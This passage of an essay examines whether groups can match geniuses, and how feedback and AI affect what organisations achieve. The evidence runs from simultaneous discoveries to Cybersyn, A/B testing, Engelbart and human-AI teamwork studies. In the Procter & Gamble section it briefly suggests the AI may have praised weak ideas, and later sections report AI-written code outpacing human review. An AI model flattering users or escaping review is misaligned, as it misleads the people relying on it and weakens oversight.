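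This is good evidence that a star can hold other people back, but weaker evidence about geniuses. The researchers chose their stars from a list of nearly 13,000 people, about 5% of the profession, and few of them can have been geniuses. It is also impossible to count the discoveries that a dead scientist would have made.

### Discoveries that several people made

If only one person alive could make a great discovery, two people would rarely make it at the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that such advances depend heavily on the knowledge a culture has already built up.

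The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 cases of shared discovery with Elinor Barber, and in 1961 he argued that genius could still exist even if scientists shared discoveries. The physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made, but it took 30 other scientists to make them all. Merton defined a genius as someone who could do the work of a considerable number of less productive scientists. By that definition, a group of other scientists could replace Kelvin, although some of the 30, such as Hermann von Helmholtz, were geniuses too.

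Coincidences like these don't show that every discovery was bound to happen. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples. If a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples at random, about 184 apples will have two hands on them and 61 will have three. These figures are quite close to Merton's list, which had 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three. But nobody will touch about 368 of the apples. With five thousand people, only about seven apples would be left untouched, so adding people helps a great deal as long as everybody can reach every apple.

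Defenders of the genius argument will say that most people could never make some discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous discoveries can't settle this, because so many of the people on it were exceptional. Someone other than Newton could have invented calculus, but perhaps only someone of similar ability. General relativity is a better example for the genius argument. David Hilbert came close to its final equations in 1915, but he was one of the greatest mathematicians alive, and Einstein had already explained his approach to him.

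### The collective brain

Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study how culture evolves, doubt that progress depends much on geniuses. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), they argue that most inventions come from luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. A society should therefore invent more if it has more people in contact with one another, and if they copy accurately and do things in different ways.

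Henrich had published a mathematical model of part of this in 2004. Each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but the results vary, with a spread β, and an occasional learner does better than the teacher. In a population of N people, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Skill therefore improves only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the society needs about 620 people. If α is eight times β, because the skill is harder to copy, it needs about 1,670. A society that is too small slowly loses the skill.

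The gain in each generation grows only with the logarithm of the population, much like the gain from keeping the best of a group's many suggestions. But the gains accumulate, and after enough generations people can make things that nobody, however clever, could have invented from nothing. Even Einstein needed a kind of geometry that Bernhard Riemann had begun to develop in the 1850s, and a friend, Marcel Grossmann, had to point it out to him.

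Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the link between population and technology in 2010 by counting the kinds of fishing tools that ten Pacific island societies had used. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. But ten societies is a small sample, and Hawaii had more than fifteen times as many people as the next largest. Good fishing tools also feed more people, so better tools may partly explain the larger populations. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that studies of other societies, especially hunter-gatherers, often found no such link, and that models like Henrich's make unrealistic assumptions about whom people copy.

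An experiment can rule out some of these explanations. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people to play a computer game in which they made a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. The larger groups were better at keeping both skills alive and improved their tools more often. But 16 people make eight times as many attempts as two, so their best attempt should be better even if they learn nothing from one another. The researchers had also shown everybody how to make both tools, so nobody had to come up with a difficult new idea.

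A later experiment by Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) had the opposite result. They asked 543 people to make paper planes. Some could study one earlier participant's plane, and others could study planes by two or four. The planes flew further from one generation to the next only when people saw a single earlier plane. Those who saw four had better examples but didn't use them well, possibly because comparing so many planes overloaded their memory. If so, a larger group offered more than one person could take in, which broadly fits the genius argument.

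### A world with a million times as many people

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology but a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom expected them to make discoveries so quickly that MegaEarth's civilisation would count as a collective superintelligence.

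MegaEarth doesn't refute the genius argument, because its population includes many geniuses. To test the argument, Bostrom would have to remove them and ask whether the remaining people, roughly seven quadrillion, could manage without them.

The commenter on *Superintelligence 5* who had doubts about fame also doubted that MegaEarth would do so well. He noted that Athens produced Aristotle when it had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals. There may be 1,000 or even 10,000 times as many composers now as in Mozart's day, but nobody can name a thousand Mozarts. He had also counted the advances on four lists of important discoveries. Advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and he guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about the same factor. He concluded that the extra scientists added almost nothing, because the scientific community couldn't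 notice or spread most of what they found.

Others on the page thought that the easy discoveries had run out. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that after publishing a simple experiment, they found the next one had to be far more complicated. The commenter's figures seem to imply that science would keep up its present rate of progress even if governments cut it back to its size in the 1700s, which the physicist doubted.

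The lists may also have left out much of the growth. A list of great discoveries tends to include a limited number from each period, just as a weekly chart has forty songs however many bands there are. The commenter himself suggested that each generation picks whoever did the most impressive thing and calls that person an Einstein. If so, we can't infer how many geniuses there are from the number of famous ones, and the shortage of Mozarts isn't much evidence against MegaEarth.

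His point about attention is more serious. If each of MegaEarth's 700,000 geniuses wrote one paper a year, and a paper took an hour to read, one of them would need eighty years without sleep to read a single year's papers. They would have to divide into fields, summarise and miss things, as scientists do now. But even with a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in researchers would multiply research output by a thousand.

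### Computing a genius by hand

The claim that no number of ordinary people could equal a genius is hard to defend if thinking is a kind of computation, because people could then in principle carry out a genius's thinking one step at a time. Yudkowsky describes a person who can't understand linear algebra but never dies or gets bored. With an endless paper tape, this person could simulate von Neumann by hand and would still not understand linear algebra.

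A large enough group could do the same thing faster. A genius's brain might perform 10^15 simple operations per second, such as adding two numbers. This follows if the brain has 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each, every neuron fires once a second, and each arriving signal takes ten operations. The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

Eight billion people who each did one operation per second would need 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours, to reproduce one second of one person's thought. Ned Block imagined the people of China simulating a human mind for an hour. At this rate, the whole world would need more than 14 years to reproduce that hour of thought. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity from his first idea to the finished theory, and the world would need a million years to reproduce eight years of his brain's activity.

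People would also have to tell one another their results. Each person would look after about 12 neurons and receive roughly 12,500 signals for every second of thought. It takes about 37 bits to identify which of 100 billion neurons has fired, so a person who takes in ten bits per second would need nearly four seconds for each signal. Receiving the signals would take about 13 hours, and sending them one by one would take another 13. With the calculation itself, the total would be around 60 hours. Slow communication would therefore slow this calculation by a factor of less than two.

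Delivery delays could matter much more. A neuron can fire about a hundred times a second, so one second of thought may contain a hundred steps that each depend on the one before. If each message went by post and took a day to arrive, those hundred steps would take more than three months.

These figures barely weaken the genius argument in practice, because a group that needs a million years to invent general relativity can't replace Einstein. The group would also be following a complete description of Einstein's brain, which nobody has, so the genius would be his rather than the group's. None of the members would need to understand the resulting theory.

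But the calculation shows that a group could, in principle, do a genius's thinking. If that thinking consists of steps that ordinary people can perform, enough people could carry it out, given enough time and the right instructions. They lack speed and organisation. Simulating neurons is also a very wasteful way to use people, since each person would use a brain capable of about 10^15 operations per second to perform one operation per second.

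For some problems, there are much better ways to divide up hard thinking. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony needed enormous tables of logarithms. A handful of leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and a few skilled calculators turned them into long lists of additions and subtractions. Between 60 and 80 other people, many of them hairdressers who had lost their wealthy customers in the Revolution, then worked through the lists. Most of them knew no mathematics beyond adding and subtracting. They filled volumes that the mathematicians could never have completed alone, though they still needed the mathematicians to tell them what to add.

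## What real-time feedback adds to an organisation

De Prony's human calculators could follow fixed instructions because the values of logarithms don't change. A company has to keep correcting its plans as its customers and rivals change. The benefit of correcting them faster depends on what the feedback changes.

In a control loop, people or machines keep a quantity near a target, as when a bakery bakes more bread whenever the shelves run low. In a learning loop, they use results to change the policy. The baker notices that fewer people buy bread on wet days and starts baking less when rain is forecast. In a self-improvement loop, they change how they learn, perhaps by hiring a statistician who can find such patterns sooner. A company can be very fast at one of these and slow at another. Vinge's 2012 talk on group minds covered response times from microseconds to days, and a single company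 might have that whole range.

### How many responses a controller needs

In 1956 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that need different responses. Suppose a machine can break down in twelve ways, each needing a different repair. A mechanic who knows three of the repairs can fix only three of the faults, however quickly somebody reports the others. A thermostat needs only two responses, on and off, because turning on the heating is the right response to a cold night, an open window and a draught under the door.

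The law sets only a minimum requirement, since a mechanic who knows all twelve repairs may still choose the wrong one. But it explains why faster reports alone can't let one person run a large company. If people can act on only about ten bits of information a second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, a chief executive can't choose a separate response to everything that goes wrong. The company has to let other people deal with most problems and refer only the exceptions to the chief executive.

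### Running Chile's factories by telex

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, tried to organise a national economy in this way. He worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how Beer came to Chile in 1971, when Salvador Allende's socialist government was rapidly taking over private companies. By the end of that year the state owned all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, asked Beer to help manage them.

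Official statistics on the economy took about six months to arrive. Beer wanted each factory to report five to seven figures every day, such as its energy use, its supply of raw materials and the share of its workers who had turned up. The 420 or so state-controlled firms would have produced nearly three thousand figures a day, which a manager spending ten seconds on each would have needed more than eight hours to read. So the team planned a computer program that would look for unusual changes and estimate whether each was a one-off, lasting or the start of a trend. The program would warn the factory first, and the government only if the factory failed to solve the problem in time.

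The team could use one mainframe computer. It built the network with telex machines, which send typed messages over long distances, after finding 400 that the previous government had bought and never installed. It also began a computer model of the whole economy and built a futuristic operations room with seven chairs, which had large buttons in the armrests for changing the pictures on the walls. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) examines how the system's structure reflected the government's ideology. For instance, Beer's attempt to protect each factory's independence suited a government that wanted socialism without Soviet-style central control.

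In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against Allende and threatened to stop food and fuel from moving. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where supplies were short and which trucks it could still use. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Gustavo Silva, an energy official, credited it with coordinating the 200 trucks whose drivers had stayed loyal.

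Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022), agrees that it bought the government time and a better bargaining position. But he points out that officials seem to have coordinated the trucks without the statistical program or the operations room, and that telegrams would have worked just as well. The strike ended when Allende brought generals into his cabinet.

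The rest of the system was much less useful. Shalizi writes that warnings reached the factories too late to catch problems early, which gave busy managers little reason to keep sending data. When the program did find a problem, its operators told the factory and the project's director at the same time, so the factory could not deal with it privately first. The operations room's screens showed slides that designers had drawn by hand. Nobody seems to have used the economic model to make a decision.

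The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973, before the team could finish, so nobody knows whether the complete system would have worked. Flores had already come to doubt that it could rescue the economy. According to Medina, he thought it couldn't deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices or a possible coup. In Ashby's terms, the government had no adequate response to these disturbances, and learning about them sooner wouldn't have given it one.

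### Testing ideas on customers

Online experiments now let companies learn from feedback much faster. They show one version of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and another to the rest, then compare what the two groups do. Ron Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's experiments, and Stefan Thomke reported in 2017 that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and several other companies each ran more than ten thousand such tests a year.

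One of their examples began in 2012, when a Microsoft employee suggested a new way to display ad headlines on Bing, the company's search engine. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer decided to test it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

The managers had failed to recognise a good idea, and the experiment showed its value within hours. This may be the most important thing fast feedback adds to a group's intelligence, since a group can gain more from judging ideas better than from adding members. Kohavi and Thomke report that only 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing have positive results, so even experienced staff are evidently poor judges of their own ideas.

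Large companies also learn faster from experiments than small ones. Suppose 5% of visitors to a shop's website buy something, and the owner wants to know whether a new design raises that to 5.25%. A standard rule of thumb calls for about 122,000 visitors to each version. A site with a million visitors a day could have enough in six hours, though it would normally run the test for at least a week because people shop differently at weekends. A site with 200 visitors a day would need more than three years, and faster computers wouldn't shorten the test because the limit is the number of visitors.

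Experiments can also keep a company making small improvements to a product that it ought to replace. *The Automatic Corporation*, an essay that describes companies as feedback loops, suggests that an automated company could avoid this by spending some of its resources on randomly chosen products quite unlike its existing ones. That would move it away from its current design, but almost any product chosen at random would be useless, so someone would still have to think of promising ones to try.

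### Correcting too much

In the beer distribution game, which is unrelated to Stafford Beer, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they've received and order more stock from the next player up the chain. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Each case of beer in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Only the retailer sees what they buy.

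In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman analysed the results of 11 teams. Customer demand doubled once and then stayed constant, but on average the factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week. The teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 that Sterman calculated for a good ordering rule. The players took account of only about a third of the beer they had already ordered, so they ordered much of it again.

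More frequent measurement can make this mistake worse. Suppose a shop manager wants 100 radios in stock but has only 80, and deliveries take four weeks. Every week she orders enough to replace that week's sales, plus 20 more to make up the shortage. She does this four times before the first delivery arrives, so she ends up with 160 radios. If she checked her stock every day and followed the same rule, she would order the extra 20 radios 28 times and end up with 640.

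She could avoid the problem by counting the radios she had already ordered. Faster deliveries would help too. But if only her reports get faster, she will repeat her mistake more often.

### Mistakes at the speed of software

High-frequency trading firms use programs that make individual trades much faster than anybody could check them. *The Automatic Corporation* calls these firms "already pure software", which is an overstatement because people write the programs and can turn them off.

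On 1 August 2012 an error in such a program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States. The regulator later found that Knight's staff had installed a new program on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. The new program reused a switch that had once started an old routine, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When trading opened, the eighth server ran the old routine, which kept sending orders without counting how many had already gone through.

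While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Before trading opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new program from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old routine too.

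Knight traded in fractions of a second but took most of an hour to correct its own mistakes. Controls that halt trading just as quickly can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the main American share index was briefly about 9% down on the day, a futures exchange automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

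### Hitting the wrong target

Feedback improves whatever a company measures, which may not be what it wants. The American bank Wells Fargo set its branches targets for selling extra accounts to existing customers. According to a 2015 lawsuit by the city of Los Angeles, district managers reviewed every branch's sales four times a day. Staff met their targets partly by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank later estimated that there might have been 3.5 million such accounts.

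Shalizi notes that Chilean factories could have fudged their figures in a similar way, to hide problems or get easier targets, if Cybersyn had ever become important enough to make this worthwhile.

A measure can also mislead a company when nobody is cheating. Kohavi and his colleagues described a bug that made Bing show some users very poor search results. Those users made over 10% more searches because they couldn't find what they wanted. They also brought in over 30% more revenue because the advertisements had become more useful than the results. A company that automatically kept every change raising these two numbers would have kept the bug.

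### Waiting for the result

Some results take years to arrive, and computers can't shorten the wait. It takes at least five years to find out how many patients survive for five years after taking a new drug. Researchers often measure something quicker instead, which is risky. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A doctor could see within days whether a drug had suppressed them. But when an American trial gave 755 patients one of two such drugs and 743 a placebo, 63 of the patients on the drugs died during an average follow-up of about ten months, compared with 26 of those on the placebo.

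A product's reputation can also change slowly. In 2015 three researchers at Google reported that people who saw poor advertisements gradually learned to ignore all advertisements. A week-long experiment would miss most of this, so Google had to measure the effect over a longer period. It then halved the number of advertisements in searches on mobile phones.

### Whether a company can keep making itself smarter

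Benthall argued that organisations were already making themselves smarter. If each improvement made the next one easier, a company might improve faster and faster until it far surpassed all others.

The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closer than most people to trying this. In 1962 he proposed using computers to help people think. His strategy, which he called bootstrapping, was for a team to build better tools, use them to build still better ones, and so on. He later divided an organisation's activities into A, its ordinary work; B, improving that work; and C, getting better at improving it. He thought organisations neglected C, which is roughly the self-improvement loop. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents.

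Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about Engelbart in November 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to improve one another until it can take over most industries. He thought Engelbart was in an almost ideal position to try this, because Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century years before most people did. But Engelbart's tools don't seem to have made his team radically more productive, and the team broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to succeed where Engelbart had failed.

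Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools hadn't improved the part of the work that mattered, which was thinking. For example, Engelbart might have expected a word processor to make writers 20% more productive. If he had overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%, because the software couldn't help with the hidden mental work of finding a good argument. This resembles Amdahl's law, with thinking as the part of the job that extra machinery doesn't speed up.

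He also argued that a company can't improve itself very quickly if most of its progress comes from outside. If Engelbart's team produced only 1% of the technology it used, making the team 50% more productive would speed up its overall progress by 0.5%. The team still had to wait for others to design better chips.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on k, the number of further reactions each one causes. If each improvement leads to another half as large, so that k is 0.5, a first gain of 10 points eventually leads to a total of 20. If k is 1.5, the first ten gains alone total more than 1,100. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later post in the debate, he said that Engelbart had lacked a strong and lasting feedback loop of this kind. He added that feeding progress back into itself doesn't guarantee acceleration, because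 the returns may diminish too quickly.

Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's figure that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive. He also asked why only changes to the mind itself should count as recursive, when many earlier inventions had made further inventions easier. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how much of the gain goes into making better tools, and that most office work doesn't make better tools.

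Engelbart's failure can't settle the argument, because both Hanson and Yudkowsky could explain it. Hanson's objection seems right about humanity as a whole. Writing, mathematics and computers have helped people invent more without any change to their brains. But these gains spread to everybody, so they rarely give one company a lasting lead. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers help people design better computers, and that no company or country had used this to take over the world.

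A company also has only limited ways to improve its people. It can replace them, but only with other people. Once it has hired the best of a million applicants, it can't gain as much again by hiring someone better, because probably nobody is as far above that person as that person is above the average.

An organisation can also rearrange its people. Removing the queues that hold up approvals will make its decisions much faster, but it can make that gain only once. Training helps too, although new employees have to start from the beginning. Yudkowsky thought that no software could turn an average user into another Engelbart, and that doing so would probably require rewiring their brain.

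Software doesn't have this limitation, because engineers can rewrite it and copy the improved version onto every machine the company owns. A company might therefore improve itself much further if software did most of its research, including research on better software.

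## Organisations of people and AI together

In most companies that use AI, a person asks the AI for something and then decides what to keep from what it produces. It isn't hard for the two together to do better than the person alone, but it is much harder for them to do better than either one alone. The person is making the result worse if the AI would have done better by itself.

### Chess players with computers

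Chess players tried working with computers early. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers caught both players' tactical mistakes, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes freestyle chess as a form of the game in which people could use computers without restriction. A person and computer playing together became known as a centaur. Eight online tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. Two amateurs with three computers won the first against teams that included grandmasters, apparently because they were better at using the machines. *Modeling the Centaur* reports that centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines.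 Players said they had learned where they were better than their program, even though it was much stronger overall.

The people in these teams usually contributed very little chess. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) describes their main job as choosing between programs that gave conflicting advice. People improved the team only while they could tell when a program was wrong. Chess programs later became so strong that a human partner no longer helped, and by 2024 a program also did the choosing.

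### The better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone. Psychologists who study groups call this weak synergy, as opposed to strong synergy, in which the combination beats its best member.

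The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of cases, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

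One of the studies they describe gave people the same kind of help with different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. The bird-watchers got most of this possible gain. The people reading reviews would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. They had the same problem as the people in Amir and colleagues' experiment who couldn't recognise a winning move.

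Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI and asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. The results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. On these, people and AI together scored an average of 0.19 standard deviations above the better partner alone, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. The overall result might therefore be different with generative AI, which produces text, images and code.

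*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps) to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Excluding the eight most unusual experiments reduced that gap to 0.20.

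Choosing the better partner after seeing the results probably makes the combinations look slightly weaker than they are, as in some studies of human groups. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many must have tested models that companies no longer use. But newer models may not help the combination. In the 2024 analysis, people lowered performance most when the AI was better than they were, and that will happen more often as AI improves.

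Combinations of people and AI also did better when the two handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies from the 2024 analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Combinations tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when people saw the AI's explanations and then found out whether the answers were right. Where people got explanations without feedback, the combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments might explain the results.

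### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues asked 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to spend a day in mid-2024 developing proposals for problems from their own business units. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had worked alone, in a pair or with AI.

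| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Chance of a top-10% proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 6% |
| Pair | +0.24 | 10% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 8% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15% |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, using half the labour. Once AI was available, a second person added almost nothing to the average. The pairs with AI produced the most outstanding proposals, which may matter more than the average to a company that will develop only a few. However, the evidence that they beat individuals with AI on this measure is weak.

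Each person or pair had to think of five ideas and choose one to develop. AI improved the ideas but didn't help people choose among them. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. A random choice would have been right 20% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the AI may have praised weak ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when they hadn't worked them out for themselves.

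Nobody in the trial tested the AI alone, so we can't tell whether people and AI together did better than the AI would have. Many participants kept over three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, so the AI might have done almost as well by itself. The proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long, which may have impressed the judges.

### When writing outpaces review

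A company has to produce proposals, check them, approve them and carry them out. AI may speed up some of these stages much more than others.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its technology chief had told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before adding them. By April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer was 2.09 times its early 2025 level. Developers chose when to start using AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, the researchers attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

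The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

To see why review came under so much pressure, suppose every change to a program goes through five stages, each with its own staff, and AI makes writing the code ten times faster.

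| Stage | Most changes per week, before | Most changes per week, after | Days of work per change, before | Days of work per change, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Writing | 10 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Review | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 15 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Final approval | 14 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole process | 10 | 12 | 10 | 5.5 |

The company used to finish ten changes a week, which was all its writers could produce. Writing is now ten times faster, but the company finishes only 12 changes a week because its reviewers can't check more. If it doubles the number of reviewers, it will finish 14 a week, and final approval will then be the limit.

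Each change now needs 5.5 days of work instead of ten. By Amdahl's law it could never need less than five, however fast the writing became. But customers may wait longer than before. If the planners work at full speed, the writers will send 20 changes a week to reviewers who can check 12, so the queue will grow by eight every week. After ten weeks the queue will hold 80 changes, and a new one will wait almost seven weeks for review.

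The company could tell its writers to slow down, but it is tempting to review less instead. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes still took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to approval. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, face similar pressure. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For what it calls fleet operators, who seem to be people running many AI agents at once, the share was below 30%. The same group's share was only about 50% before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole gap.

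Less human review doesn't necessarily mean worse software. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. That measure wouldn't reveal problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change a year later. But the result does suggest that some of the old review was unnecessary or that AI reviewers can do part of it. If they can do nearly all of it, the bottleneck will move to a stage that still needs people.

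### From code to finished products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code became finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

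Demirer and colleagues blame the stages that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two matter equally at some stage and human effort stays the same, doubling the AI's output would raise the stage's output by 21%. Multiplying the AI's output by ten would raise it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount would add hardly anything more.

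The bottleneck probably isn't the whole explanation. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job, and developers may split the same work into more pieces, so the early figures could exaggerate how much useful work there was to pass on. A release can also contain more improvements than before. But users don't seem to have gained much. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good, or people hadn't found them yet.

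These figures cover software, where AI has advanced furthest, and mostly leave out programs that companies write for their own use. They still show that a company can't use how much faster its staff produce drafts to judge how much more capable it has become.

### AI as the link between people

AI can also carry information between people. Someone might read a good summary instead of listening to four colleagues, and two people without a common language can each use their own. If slow communication is what keeps a group from thinking as one, this could raise the group's intelligence even if the AI contributed no ideas.

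Translation has the clearest economic benefit. In 2014 eBay began using better machine translation to show American listings to Spanish-speaking customers in Latin America. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu estimated in 2019 that this raised exports on the site by about 11%.

Departments can also have something like a language barrier. When staff at Procter & Gamble worked without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, even when people worked alone. But the AI did this by supplying some of the missing expertise. It didn't help colleagues understand each other, and it couldn't have supplied anything that only a colleague knew.

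Researchers have also used AI to mediate discussions. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported an experiment in which people who disagreed about gun control chatted online, and an AI suggested more considerate ways to phrase some of their messages. People said the conversations were better, but their opinions about gun control didn't change.

A team led by researchers at Google DeepMind went further in 2024 with a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked with small groups of people in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age:

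1. Each member privately wrote an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one that should do best in a vote.
4. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

Members preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The human mediators were other participants, so a professional might have done better.

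The Habermas Machine reduces the communication a group needs, because each member reads one statement instead of everybody's opinion. The reduction would be much larger in a group of five hundred. But the experiment measured agreement on questions with no agreed right answer. A group can agree more and still be wrong, so this is weak evidence that linking people through the machine made anyone think better.

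If 35 people share an hour's conversation equally, each can speak for less than two minutes. A system from Louis Rosenberg and colleagues at the company Unanimous AI instead divides people into small groups that talk at the same time. An AI agent in each group picks out the main points, passes them to another group and brings back that group's points. In 2024, Rosenberg's team reported that groups of about 35 people using the system got 80.5% of the questions right on an intelligence test made of visual puzzles, compared with 45.6% for people working alone. The team calculated that the groups had performed like a person with an IQ of 128.

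That is an impressive gain over the average member, but it falls short of strong synergy. The cleverest of 35 randomly chosen people would be expected to have an IQ of about 130. A simple vote would also beat the average member on many puzzles, because people who don't know the answer tend to pick different wrong ones. The AI links let a large group hold a useful conversation, which is hard otherwise, but they didn't clearly make the group perform better than its best member.

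None of these systems makes people read or listen faster. They still have to choose what each person hears, so they can leave out an important detail, just as a manager's summary can. But an AI has one advantage over a chain of managers, which is that it can read all the original reports. A thousand one-page reports might contain half a million words, which would take a person over 30 hours to read. In 2024 Google said its Gemini 1.5 Pro model could take in more than 700,000 words at once.

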